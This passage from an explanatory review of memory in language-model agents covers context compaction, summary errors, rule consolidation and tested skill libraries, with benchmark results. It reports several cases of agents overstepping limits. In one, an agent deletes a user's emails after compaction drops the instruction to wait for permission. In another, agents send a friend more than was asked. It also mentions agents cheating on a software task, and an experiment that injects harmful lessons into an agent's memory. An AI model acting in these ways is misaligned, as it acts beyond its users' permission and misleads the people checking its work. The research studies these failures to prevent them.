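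In a check against labelled entries, unsupported entries were correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6% against 92.2%). Jev also tends to reject entries that do have a source, so the percentages in the table are upper limits. The last section's figure is especially hard to interpret because many of its entries may only have restated the task. OpenClaw requires the user's request to come first among the pending requests, but Jev didn't count the user's instructions as a source, since they stayed in view.

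Some of these entries led to failed runs, though. Of the 44 failed runs, Min and Chen excluded nine from a scenario with a faulty reference solution. In 29 of the other 35, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific summary entry. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in the outputs, three were contradicted by them, and only four were supported.

In 15 runs, the summary changed the meaning of the task. In one, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend, Leslie, with movie titles "as per their request". The summary's to-do item was to send Leslie the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones she hadn't asked for. In five other runs, the summary added a deliverable that wasn't part of the task. For example, after a refund, the agent submitted a transaction number as its answer because a to-do item called for a report, although the task required no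 answer.

The 29 runs are less varied than they may seem, because one scenario accounts for nine of the 35 failures. When Min and Chen counted each failure pattern once per scenario, 15 of 19 cases followed a summary entry. Language models traced the failures, and two separate rounds gave the same result on whether the failing action came from the summary. But nobody replayed those runs without the entry, so the tracing doesn't meet Pakhomov and Nijkamp's standard.

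### Most unsupported entries are new

Min and Chen found that it was uncommon for a false line to pass from summary to summary for the rest of a run. Only 20.5% of the unsupported entries under decisions and to-do items reappeared in the next summary. Three summaries later, 5.3% were still there. Supported entries of the same kind didn't last much longer (22.6% and 10.1%).

Yet the number of unsupported entries under those two headings stayed at about four per summary (4.3 in the first, 3.9 in the second and 3.8 in later ones). Each time, the summariser dropped most of the old unsupported entries and wrote new ones. Xiao and colleagues had seen a planted error fade similarly when an agent rewrote its whole memory after every turn.

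A developer who deletes one bad line from a summary may therefore have to deal with another bad line after the next compaction. A short-lived error can also cause lasting harm, because the agent can't unsend a message to Leslie. An error that is also stored elsewhere, such as Gemini's false goals in Pokémon, can return after the summariser drops it.

Two features of the measurement could make errors look shorter-lived than they are. Min and Chen matched entries only when their wording was nearly identical, so they counted a thoroughly reworded copy as new. They also counted the previous summary as a source, so an unsupported entry in the first summary, such as "Leslie wants the whole list", could pass as supported if it survived into the second. Min and Chen say this is why the unsupported share of decisions and to-do items fell from 54.9% in first summaries to 29.6% from the third onwards.

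### Pruning the summary

Min and Chen's remedy, source-judged compaction, adds a check between the summariser and the agent:

1. The summariser writes its summary as usual.
2. Software splits the summary into entries and searches the environment's outputs for relevant passages.
3. Jev reads the entries, the passages and the previous summary, and gives each entry a score.
4. The software deletes every entry that scores below 0.5 and leaves the others exactly as they were.
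5. The agent continues from the pruned summary, which also becomes the previous summary at the next compaction.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents solved in all three runs. OfficeBench is a set of office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Tasks and model | Full history | Ordinary compaction | With pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
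| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

Pruning helped in every row, by 2.1 to 8.9 points. The smallest gain was two tasks out of 95, and in that setting the average success rate fell by one point. The judge cost less than a fifth of a cent per task.

The choice of judge affected the scores. When the summarising model judged its own entries, the scores fell below those of ordinary compaction in three of the four settings. The model was also less consistent than Jev, changing its verdict on 8.6% of entries over five repeats of the same requests, compared with 2.1% for Jev.

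The method would probably miss the error about order 14, because Jev's question was whether an entry contained information from an output, and "order 14 arrived on day 30" contains a real order number and a real date. Pruning also can't restore omitted details, and it sometimes removes useful ones. On one task, pruning deleted a correct note that a text message should go only to newly registered people, and MiniMax-M3 then failed in two of three runs.

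The tests also differed from a long run in two ways. Min and Chen triggered compaction at only 4,096 tokens in AppWorld and 2,048 in OfficeBench, and the user's single instruction always stayed visible. If an owner gave new instructions every week, the summary would replace the older ones, and the judge would have to count them as sources too, which nobody has tested.

*Slipstream* describes a check that can catch omissions from summaries. The agent keeps working from its full history while the summariser writes. A judge then compares the summary with what the agent did in the meantime, and the system repairs the summary if it lacks something the agent used. In tests with two small open models, this raised accuracy by up to 8.8 points.

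The check works because many errors show up quickly. In the search tasks, 97% of the first visible errors came at the first step after compaction, and in the coding tasks, 88% came within three steps. But if the agent needs the noon deadline only when it next orders stock, a few steps spent answering customers won't reveal that the deadline is missing.

### MemGPT keeps the messages outside the window

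Packer and colleagues designed MemGPT to keep the original messages after a summary replaces them in the context window. The window holds fixed instructions, a block of notes that the agent can edit, and a queue of recent messages. The queue begins with a recursive summary of the messages that have already left it.

When the context window is about 70% full, the software warns the agent to save anything important. At 100%, it removes a batch of messages, for example half a window's worth, and writes a new summary from the previous summary and that batch. Every message also goes into a database called recall storage, where it remains searchable by the agent indefinitely.

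A false line in the editable notes stays until the agent changes it, as in the Pokémon knowledge bases. A false line in the summary goes through another rewrite each time the queue overflows. Neither error changes the messages in recall storage, so if the summary wrongly lists order 14 as having arrived on day 30, a search can still find the supplier's email.

However, the database stores the agent's own messages along with everyone else's. The same search may return the agent's message from the morning of day 30, "order 14 has arrived", which appears to confirm the summary. Search results are also added to the end of the queue, so the next summary can include both the email and the false message. If nobody has checked the storeroom, no message can show whether the goods are there now.

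MemGPT lets the model decide whether to search, so the agent may never do so, as with the unread notes in Vending-Bench. If a summary omits the noon deadline, the agent has especially little reason to search, because it doesn't know there is a deadline to look up.

Packer and colleagues tested retrieval with questions about five earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly from a summary of those conversations and 92.5% when it could search the full record through MemGPT. The models are old, but the size of the gap suggests that the summaries had lost a lot of relevant detail. Every question referred explicitly to a past conversation, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would search the record without that hint.

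### Reversible and irreversible compression

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) calls compression reversible if the system can recover what it left out when that information is needed to answer a later question. MemGPT's summary is reversible in this sense because the original messages are still stored. Ordinary compaction is irreversible unless the software keeps a copy of the history.

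They also show why better summarising can't solve the problem entirely. A summariser has to choose what to keep before it knows the question. If the memory retains too little information, the chance of a wrong answer is at least

(*H* − *B* − 1) / log₂ *N*

Here *N* is the number of possible answers, *H* is the uncertainty, in bits, about the answer once the question is known, and *B* is the number of bits of information in the memory. With 1,024 equally likely answers, *H* is 10 bits. If the memory holds only 4 bits, at least (10 − 4 − 1) / 10, or half, of the answers will be wrong, however good the summariser's instructions are. An archive avoids this limit because the system can fetch more information after the question arrives.

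Colaco and Lahjouji compared summaries with an archive, using a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model read a long document containing twelve scattered facts in chunks, and the system compacted its memory at regular intervals. One version replaced the memory with a summary each time. The other kept every chunk in an archive and retrieved the relevant one for each question. Recall stayed near 95% with the archive. With summaries, it was between 33% and 56%, and was lowest when compaction was most frequent.

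This is good evidence that summaries lose facts, but the model was tiny and the test used only twelve facts. The test also required retrieval, so there was no risk that an agent would never look in the archive. All the facts were true, so the experiment can't show whether an archive helps an agent correct a false one.

Salle and colleagues found no measurable improvement from keeping the history. In their experiments, the software saved the full context to a file before each compaction, and the summary gave the file's location. Scores on PaperBench, where agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, stayed about the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The scores alone don't show whether the agents ignored the file or didn't need it.

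### Lost instructions and unharmed scores

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a user message prompted it to continue but did not give it permission to act, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

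The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%) and in two of the 25 where the instruction survived (8%). Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have come from other changes in the summary. Wang and colleagues show one session in which the summary had changed a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional emails.

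They then inserted instructions into long histories of chats, tool use and research. On average, only 17% survived compaction. Many more survived in shorter histories, about 90% in some tests at 10,000 tokens. But each chat history was artificially joined from about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first as irrelevant by the last. No summariser kept more than 28.6% of 126 instructions that occurred naturally in coding tasks.

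Salle and colleagues found much less harm when they measured finished work. They triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction on PaperBench, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. With only a few tasks and two runs per task, they could have missed small effects.

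These results are consistent if compaction mainly harms information that exists only in the conversation. A coding agent can reread its files after compaction, but an instruction about how to work may not be recorded anywhere else. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

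*CompAct-Bench* supports this explanation. It uses 200 tasks that a fixed agent had solved in all three attempts. The team stopped a successful run partway, had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. The agent then solved 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

In search tasks, whose findings existed only in the history, success fell from 53% when compaction came a quarter of the way through the run to 35% when it came three quarters of the way through. In coding tasks, success rose from 64% to 86% between the same two points, because more of the work was already in the files. At the early point, coding agents that resumed without a summary did slightly better (67%) than those with one (64%). At the later point, the summary raised success from 72% to 86%.

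The low overall score also reflects the test's strict limit on actions. Agents had no more actions left than the original run had used, so they had little opportunity to rediscover what the summary had lost. By contrast, Salle and colleagues' agents worked for hours and could reread their files.

Compaction would do little damage to a shop agent's knowledge of stock levels or the bank balance, since the agent can look those up. An owner's instruction never to order from a certain supplier is more likely to be lost. Salle and colleagues didn't find that lost rules led to cheating in the software task, because the cheating they saw had begun before the first compaction. The inbox experiment is a clearer warning, but it tested only one model on one instruction.

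Wang and colleagues propose using a separate extractor, rather than the summariser, to collect such instructions and add them to the context after each compaction. With this method, more than 90% of the instructions survived in all three kinds of history, and the agent followed them in 93% to 96% of test questions. Telling the summariser to look for instructions worked less well, with under 40% surviving in the chats. However, any instruction the extractor misread would also be added back after every compaction.

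## Turning past runs into written rules

Consolidation draws general lessons from several finished runs, whereas compaction works within one run. The agent reads these lessons before later tasks. For instance, after orders 14 to 20, the shop agent might write "this supplier delivers on the expected date, so restock that morning".

The memory's designer then has to decide whether to keep the trajectories, the rules or both. The trajectory from day 30 lets a later reader see what went wrong with order 14. The rule doesn't even show how many deliveries it is based on, or how many were late.

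### The case for rules

Trajectories accumulate with every task, and eventually the agent can't read them all. They are also hard to apply to new tasks. The record of one late delivery is full of details about that supplier and that week, and an agent dealing with a new supplier has to work out which of them matter. A good rule records what matters, so the agent doesn't have to work it out each time.

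Good rules can help a lot. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues tested an agent on 30 AppWorld tasks, with and without rules prepared by another model. The agent succeeded on 23% of the tasks without rules, 40% with useful rules and 20% with wrong ones. Compared with having no rules, it completed about five more tasks with the useful rules and one fewer with the wrong ones.

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) compared written lessons with a full history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 30 questions from a 2024 school mathematics competition one after another, without being told which answers were right. It solved 15 when it kept a page of strategies that it rewrote after each question. It solved only 8 when it could instead see every earlier question and answer, fewer than the 11 it solved with the same instructions and an empty memory.

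Much of that advantage probably came from having less to read. When the software pasted in only the three most similar earlier questions and the model's answers, Claude solved 13. On a larger set of 133 questions, pasting in similar records did about as well as rewriting (39.1% against 38.4%). In these tests, rules worked clearly better than an unsorted history but hardly better than a few well-chosen old records.

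Written rules also depend on the model that writes them. GPT-4o mini did worse on the 2024 questions with a rewritten memory than with none. Suzgun and colleagues think weaker models solve too few problems to learn good strategies, so they fill their memory with flawed ones.

Five systems come up repeatedly in research on consolidation:

- Reflexion has the model reflect in words on a failed attempt, and uses the reflection to plan better.
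- ExpeL extracts lessons that apply across tasks.
- Agent Workflow Memory turns past runs into reusable workflows.
- Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps one text of strategies and code snippets, which the model rewrites as it goes.
- ACE, short for Agentic Context Engineering, keeps a list of short items and updates them individually.

### A rewrite that erased the store

A model that rewrites its whole memory has to copy out earlier content to keep it. Suzgun and colleagues saw models replace that content with just a remark that it had been preserved.

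In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a more drastic loss, which they call context collapse. When they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, the memory held 18,282 tokens at step 60 and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached with no memory.

ACE avoids such rewrites by updating a list item by item. One model call extracts lessons from a finished attempt, another turns them into new items, and ordinary code adds the items to the list. Each item has an identifier and a count of how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. ACE completed 76.2% of AppWorld's standard test tasks with these updates and 67.3% without them.

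Item-by-item updates preserve false rules as well as true ones, since an item stays until something removes it. To measure the harm, Zhang, Hu and colleagues told the lesson-writing model to produce harmful lessons at regular intervals while ACE learned to label terms in financial reports. Accuracy was 70.7% without ACE. With ACE, it was 78.3% with no harmful lessons, 76.1% when every fifth step produced one, and 66.7% when every step did.

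So a store of mostly good rules can tolerate some bad ones. But ACE had access to the correct answers when it learned its other lessons. When it learned during the test, without those answers, its accuracy on the same task was 67.3%, which is also worse than with no memory.

### Faulty rules from correct solutions

A bad rule can come from misleading evidence or from a mistake in writing the rule. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving models correct solutions to learn from. The main test used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, where the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and works out how to turn the first grid of each pair into the second. A program generated the puzzles, so the researchers knew which of six families each belonged to.

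The researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model then wrote rules from the correct solutions to those puzzles and tried them again. It solved 18 when it wrote its rules from all the solutions in one pass, but only 10 when it updated them after each puzzle, for ten rounds. In their abstract, the researchers report that it failed 54% of the puzzles, but by their counts, this is roughly the share it still solved (10 of 19, or 52.6%).

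The fall from 19 to 10 overstates the damage, because a model that solves a hard puzzle once may miss it the next time. In ten repetitions of the whole test, rules updated after each puzzle still did worse, averaging 55.8% accuracy, but one-pass rules averaged only 70.0%, no longer close to a perfect score.

The team also tested a wider set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs. Its average accuracy on these was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The average hardly changed after one round, but the model failed 11 of the puzzles in all ten runs, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The rules had made some puzzles easier and others much harder, which the average alone doesn't show.

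### Gains before the decline

Consolidation often helped at first. On ScienceWorld, a set of text-based school science tasks, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined through step 100, sometimes to below the score without memory. On WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent using Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.64 after learning from 8 examples but 0.20 after 128, the same score as with no memory.

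Stronger models showed a similar pattern when they managed their own memory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran four of them in a coding agent that let them freely inspect, revise and delete entries. The table gives the number of puzzles solved out of 50.

| Model | No memory | Best score | Step of best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 | 32 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 | 64 | 24 |
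| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 | 64 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 | 128 | 9 |

The researchers say all four ended at or below their score without memory, but Sonnet 5 finished four puzzles above its no-memory score. The best score is the highest of several noisy measurements, so later scores would be somewhat lower even if the memory stayed equally good. Noise is a less plausible explanation for GLM 5.2, which lost its entire gain.

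Longer prompts don't explain the decline either. Padding the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. An automatic search for better instructions recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3% on a memory that had gone through ten rounds. The new instructions were to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore any that conflicted with the model's own reasoning.

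### Wrong grouping, lost conditions and overfitting

Zhang, Lin and colleagues trace the faulty rules to three causes. One is wrong grouping, where the model draws a single lesson from tasks that have little in common. When it had to write rules from every eight new examples, it often merged puzzles from different families. When it could keep the examples instead, it took 71 steps (568 examples) for its store to cover all six families. A model that has to generalise immediately may not have seen enough examples to know which ones belong together.

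Rules can also lose the conditions under which they apply, just as the supplier's delivery terms can lose the noon deadline. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, lessons about moving an object misled the agent when it also had to clean the object first. In a series of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, overgeneralised entries built up about five times as fast in a store that the model updated with every new task as in stores built for one task each. A model judged which entries were overgeneralised.

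Overfitting, the opposite mistake, occurs when the examples are too alike. After repeated updates on puzzles from one family, the model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Similarly, if a shop agent has dealt with only one supplier, and that supplier is punctual, its delivery rule could fail for other suppliers.

A single faulty rule can lower the score. One stored WebShop workflow led the agent to keep clicking through to the next page when it should have bought the item. When the researchers removed only that workflow from the memory, the success rate rose. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call for this kind of direct test.

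The team also varied what the model could do during an update. The next table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy on new puzzles, in most cases after 400 updates with one example each.

| Memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.6% |
| Rules, with old ones open to rewriting | 43.2% |
| Rules, adding only | 50.0% |
| Rules, adding and deleting | 64.0% |
| Rules, adding only, with old ones hidden from the writer | 70.0% |
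| The solutions themselves, with no rules | 76.6% |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step, but their results are only weak evidence for this. Preventing rewriting raised scores by 7 points, about as much as scores varied between runs. Hiding the old rules added another 20 points, probably because old rules influence new ones, so a model that has already written "restock on the expected date" interprets the next delivery according to that rule. However, hiding the old rules didn't help when each update covered eight examples. It also kept the model from avoiding duplicates, and the store eventually outgrew the context window.

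Less frequent updates are more practical. Even with rewriting allowed, increasing the number of examples per update from one to 32 raised accuracy after 400 examples from 43.2% to 59.0%. A shop agent could keep its delivery records and write its rules from all of them once a month, rather than revising the rules after every order.

### How a deleted rule can return

Rules rebuilt from records are only as good as the records. The puzzle solver had correct solutions to work from, but a shop agent has records of its own past behaviour, which its old rules influenced. The new rules can therefore reproduce old errors.

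Deleting the rule "restock on the morning of the expected date" does not delete the records of the runs it influenced, or any further rule the model has already written from those records, such as "book the stocking helper for the morning of every delivery day". To keep both rules from coming back, someone would have to delete them and also revise or exclude those records, which requires knowing which rules the agent could see during each run.

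Wang and colleagues break the risk for one round of rule-writing into three probabilities:

*P* = *q* × *α* × *η*

Here *q* is the probability that the model reads at least one trajectory produced with a bad rule in context, *α* is the probability that it then writes a bad rule, and *η* is the probability that the store accepts that rule. If these were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the risk per round would be their product, 0.15. If they stayed the same for ten independent rounds, the chance of storing at least one bad rule this way would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Excluding suspect trajectories lowers *q*, and checking new rules before storing them lowers *η*.

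There is limited evidence that this happens in practice. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as bad if agents did at least 5 points worse on test tasks where they retrieved it than on those where they didn't. They also traced which earlier rules were in the agent's context during the runs that produced each new rule. In most of the six settings, new rules were flagged more often if at least one of those earlier rules had been flagged, by as much as 55 percentage points.

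Error reproduction would produce this result, but so would other causes. Agents may retrieve certain rules mainly on difficult tasks, which would make both those rules and their descendants look bad. A rule needed only three retrievals to be labeled. The researchers give no group sizes, and they hadn't checked the totals against the detailed logs. They describe the result as an association, which doesn't establish that any particular error passed from one rule to the next. A stronger test would plant a bad rule, let the agent work under it, delete it, and compare how often it reappeared with how often it arose in a run where it was never planted.

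### Four memories compared

Wang and colleagues' proposed design, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories and their outcomes but no rules. Before each task, the software either shows the agent a few similar past records as they are, or has a model write temporary guidance from them. The guidance can be a set of action patterns, a strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid, and the software discards it after the task. To choose among these options, the software usually consults up to ten similar past tasks and scores each option as

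average reward + 0.5 √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of past tasks consulted and *n* is how many of them used that option. The second term gives rarely used options a chance. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, less a small charge if the option needed an extra model call.

The researchers compared this design with stores that kept trajectories, rules or both. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. The table shows average success rates (%) over three runs, with Reflexion for comparison.

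| Model and tasks | Trajectories | Rules | Both | Temporary guidance | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 | 45.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 | 47.3 |
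| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 | 33.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 | 44.5 |
| Average | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 | 52.9 |

Temporary guidance performed best in seven of the nine settings. With Gemma, it scored slightly below Reflexion on ALFWorld and slightly below the store with both trajectories and rules on ScienceWorld, where its results varied by about 6 points between runs. It also used the fewest model calls on average, but only about 2% fewer than trajectory memory, which used fewer calls in five of the nine settings.

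Keeping rules alongside trajectories was worse than keeping trajectories alone in seven settings, so storing the trajectories didn't reliably stop the rules from hurting performance. Gemma did better with rules and trajectories together on WebShop and ScienceWorld, which suggests that a stronger model may write better rules or disregard them when it should.

Temporary guidance differs from the other designs both in what it stores and in how the agent uses its records, so a separate test isolated the effect of storage. Two versions of the agent used guidance in the same way, but one saved it for later tasks and the other discarded it. Discarding it worked better in all four settings, by 28.0 points on ALFWorld and 12.3 on WebShop for Llama, and by 3.3 and 6.7 points for Qwen.

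Zhang, Lin and colleagues also found trajectories hard to beat. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 91% of tasks when given all its trajectories, 75% with ACE, 69% with Agent Workflow Memory and 57% with Dynamic Cheatsheet. Results on AppWorld were more mixed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with ACE (74%) than with any set of trajectories (70% at most). The researchers had summarised each run separately, so these trajectories weren't entirely raw.

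Neither study resolves the original objection to trajectories. Wang and colleagues' agents learned from 500 training tasks, and a shop could exceed that within a year. Retrieval keeps the prompt short, but someone has to decide how much to retrieve. Qwen's success rate on ALFWorld was 86.0% when it could retrieve at most one past record, 96.0% with up to five and 91.3% with up to ten. Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need rules to carry knowledge from one kind of task to another, and recommend writing them selectively and keeping the records they are based on.

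One compromise is to check rules before storing them, which has had mixed results so far. On WebShop, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess each new rule first. This raised the success rate of the rules-only design from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the approved rules to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. They report only overall rates for this test, so it's unclear how much of either change was due to chance.

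## Skills stored as code and tested before saving

A rule such as "restock on the expected date" can stay in memory for months before anyone finds out whether it works. If the agent writes the same lesson as a program, software can test it and save it only if it passes.

The best-known library of such programs belongs to Voyager, an agent that Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to explore Minecraft. Minecraft players gather materials and make the tools they need to reach rarer materials. Voyager ran on GPT-4, which is long out of date, but later skill libraries still use much of Voyager's procedure.

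### How Voyager adds a skill

1. GPT-4 reads the agent's inventory, its surroundings and its lists of completed and failed tasks. It then proposes a new task, such as crafting a stone shovel.
2. Software retrieves the five most relevant skills from the library, and GPT-4 writes a program for the task, which can build on those skills.
3. The program runs in the game. GPT-4 receives any error messages, along with progress reports such as "I need 2 more planks".
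4. A second copy of GPT-4, the critic, reads the agent's state after the run and decides whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the critic suggests a fix and GPT-4 rewrites the program. After four unsuccessful attempts, the agent moves on to another task.
5. If the critic approves, a cheaper model describes the program in a few sentences. The software saves the program under the embedding of that description, so that a later search can find it.

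Wang and colleagues removed parts of the agent one at a time to find out which mattered. Without the critic, the agent discovered 73% fewer kinds of item. But the critic also tells the agent when to try again and when to move on, so this figure doesn't show how much of the loss came from faulty programs. The researchers didn't count the faulty programs in the library, with or without the critic.

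Without the skill library, the agent found new items at first but then levelled off. The table shows the number of prompting rounds it needed to reach certain goals, averaged over successful runs. Each goal had three runs, all successful unless marked otherwise.

| Goal | With library | Without library |
|---|---|---|
| First world: wooden tool | 6 | 7 |
| First world: stone tool | 11 | 9 |
| First world: iron tool | 21 | 29 |
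| First world: diamond tool | 102 (one run) | Never |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (two runs) |
| New world: golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| New world: lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| New world: compass | 18 | 26 |

Voyager's library made little difference in making the simplest tools. It helped more in the new world, where the agent started with an empty inventory but kept the skills it had already learned. Another agent, AutoGPT, failed all 12 attempts at the new-world goals on its own but succeeded in four of 12 with the library.

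### What the check establishes

The critic's approval means that a program appeared to work once, from one starting state, in the judgement of a language model.

The critic receives the inventory after the run but not before it. In one example from its instructions, the task is to mine three wood logs, the inventory contains four, and the correct verdict is success. The verdict would be the same if the agent had been carrying all four logs before the program started. Another example accepts a piece of rotten flesh as proof that the agent killed a zombie, although the flesh could have come from an earlier fight. The critic also sometimes rejected successful runs because it didn't recognise string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. These errors discard working programs without adding faulty ones to the library.

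A program can also pass because the agent happens to have the right tool. One of the skills that Wang and colleagues published mines ten blocks of deepslate, a stone found deep underground. It begins by equipping an iron pickaxe without checking that the inventory contains one, although GPT-4 was instructed to include such checks. The agent presumably had a pickaxe when the program passed. Voyager also keeps its inventory when it dies, so the missing check is less likely to cause trouble soon.

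Suppose the pickaxe wears out and the agent runs the skill again. The program finds no pickaxe and probably stops with an error. The inventory contains no new deepslate, so the critic rejects the attempt. GPT-4 can then read the error, add a step that crafts a pickaxe, and save the improved program. If the agent had saved only the note "I know how to mine deepslate", it would have had no failing line of code to inspect.

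But the agent may not make this repair. Voyager's published procedure has a step for adding skills but none for retesting or removing them. If four attempts fail, the software adds the task to a list that GPT-4 sees under the heading "Failed tasks that are too hard". The faulty program would then have caused a false entry in this text list, since the task wasn't too hard and the agent only lacked a pickaxe.

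Another published skill, for making planks, has a fault that a retry would hide. If the agent has no logs, the program mines one but doesn't record which type of wood it got, so the next step tries to craft an item that doesn't exist. On a second run, the program finds that log and works, so an agent that retried would see the error disappear and might leave the fault in the library. Wang and colleagues don't report either failure, but both follow from the code they published.

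Some faults never cause an error message. A shop program that reorders drinks when the shelf is low might not check for deliveries on the way. It could pass its test and later order the same drinks twice, and the only sign would be too many drinks in the storeroom.

### Correcting wrong recipes from experience

Other Minecraft agents store knowledge as text. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent with text-based knowledge and memory, and *JARVIS-1* (2023) describes one with a memory added to its model. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) counts both among the agents that rely on expert-curated data.

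Expert data makes wrong recipes less likely, but an agent can know a recipe and still fail to carry it out. In the results that Lee and colleagues cite, JARVIS-1 had the correct recipes but reached 38% of its goals overall. It reached 93% of its goals for wooden items and 8% for diamond items.

Lee and colleagues' agent, XENON, starts with three plans written by people. A small language model predicts the other recipes, and some of its predictions include items that don't exist. When XENON obtains an item, the software replaces that item's stored recipe with the ingredients XENON actually used, without using the language model.

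Failures are harder to learn from, because XENON is told only that an attempt failed. The recipe might be wrong, or the agent might have tried to craft something that it should have smelted. The software therefore counts successes (*S*) and failures (*F*) for each action on each item, and rules out an action when

*F* ≥ *S* + 2

The agent can mine, craft or smelt. If none of these actions has ever worked for an item, the software treats the recipe as wrong only after at least six failures. It then replaces the recipe's ingredients with those of similarly named items the agent has already obtained, and increases the quantities with each revision. After more than three revisions, the software treats the item as possibly nonexistent and removes it from the recipes of other items.

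Lee and colleagues scored each agent by the share of 67 goal items for which its stored recipe exactly matched the game's. After 400 episodes, XENON scored about 0.6 in one version of Minecraft and 0.9 in another. An agent that asked the language model to correct its own recipes scored about 0.4 in both, no better than one that never corrected them.

The researchers then changed the game's rules, which made some of the agents' beliefs wrong. This test used a text version of Minecraft in which every correctly planned action works. XENON still scored 0.97. When recipes changed, having the language model correct them instead scored 0.30, compared with 0.13 for no correction. When the researchers changed which actions worked, asking the model to correct its actions was no better than not correcting them.

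XENON needs an agent that can carry out its plans. In the version where it scored 0.6, the program controlling the character couldn't gather enough materials to test recipes for redstone, a material used in machinery, so XENON learned none of those recipes and reached none of the redstone goals. With the correct recipes supplied, it succeeded 75% of the time. A test can therefore fail because the agent executed a correct entry badly.

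### Programs compared with text

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI, an agent that operates websites. When a model judges a run successful, ASI writes programs for parts of it, such as searching for a product. To test them, it repeats the task using the programs in place of the original clicks.

Before this test, ASI removes any ordinary actions that come after the last call to a new program. Otherwise the replay could end by sending the answer from the first run, and the task would appear solved even if the programs did nothing. It saves a program only if a model judges that the repeated task succeeded, the run used at least one new program, and every call to a program changed the web page.

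On 812 web tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 32.7% of the time without stored skills, 36.3% with text skills from Agent Workflow Memory, and 40.4% with ASI. The researchers then separated testing from format on the shopping tasks:

| What the agent received | Tested before saving? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text to read | No | 32.6% |
| Programs to read but not run | Yes | 36.4% |
| The programs rewritten as text | Yes | 39.0% |
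| Programs it could run | Yes | 40.1% |

Skills stored as tested text did almost as well as skills stored as tested programs, so most of the advantage probably came from testing. The figure for untested text may be too low, since the main results list 34.8% for the same method on the same website. Even with that higher figure, the change from untested to tested text would account for 4.2 of the 5.3 points gained. Different methods produced the tested and untested text, however, so testing may not explain the whole difference between them.

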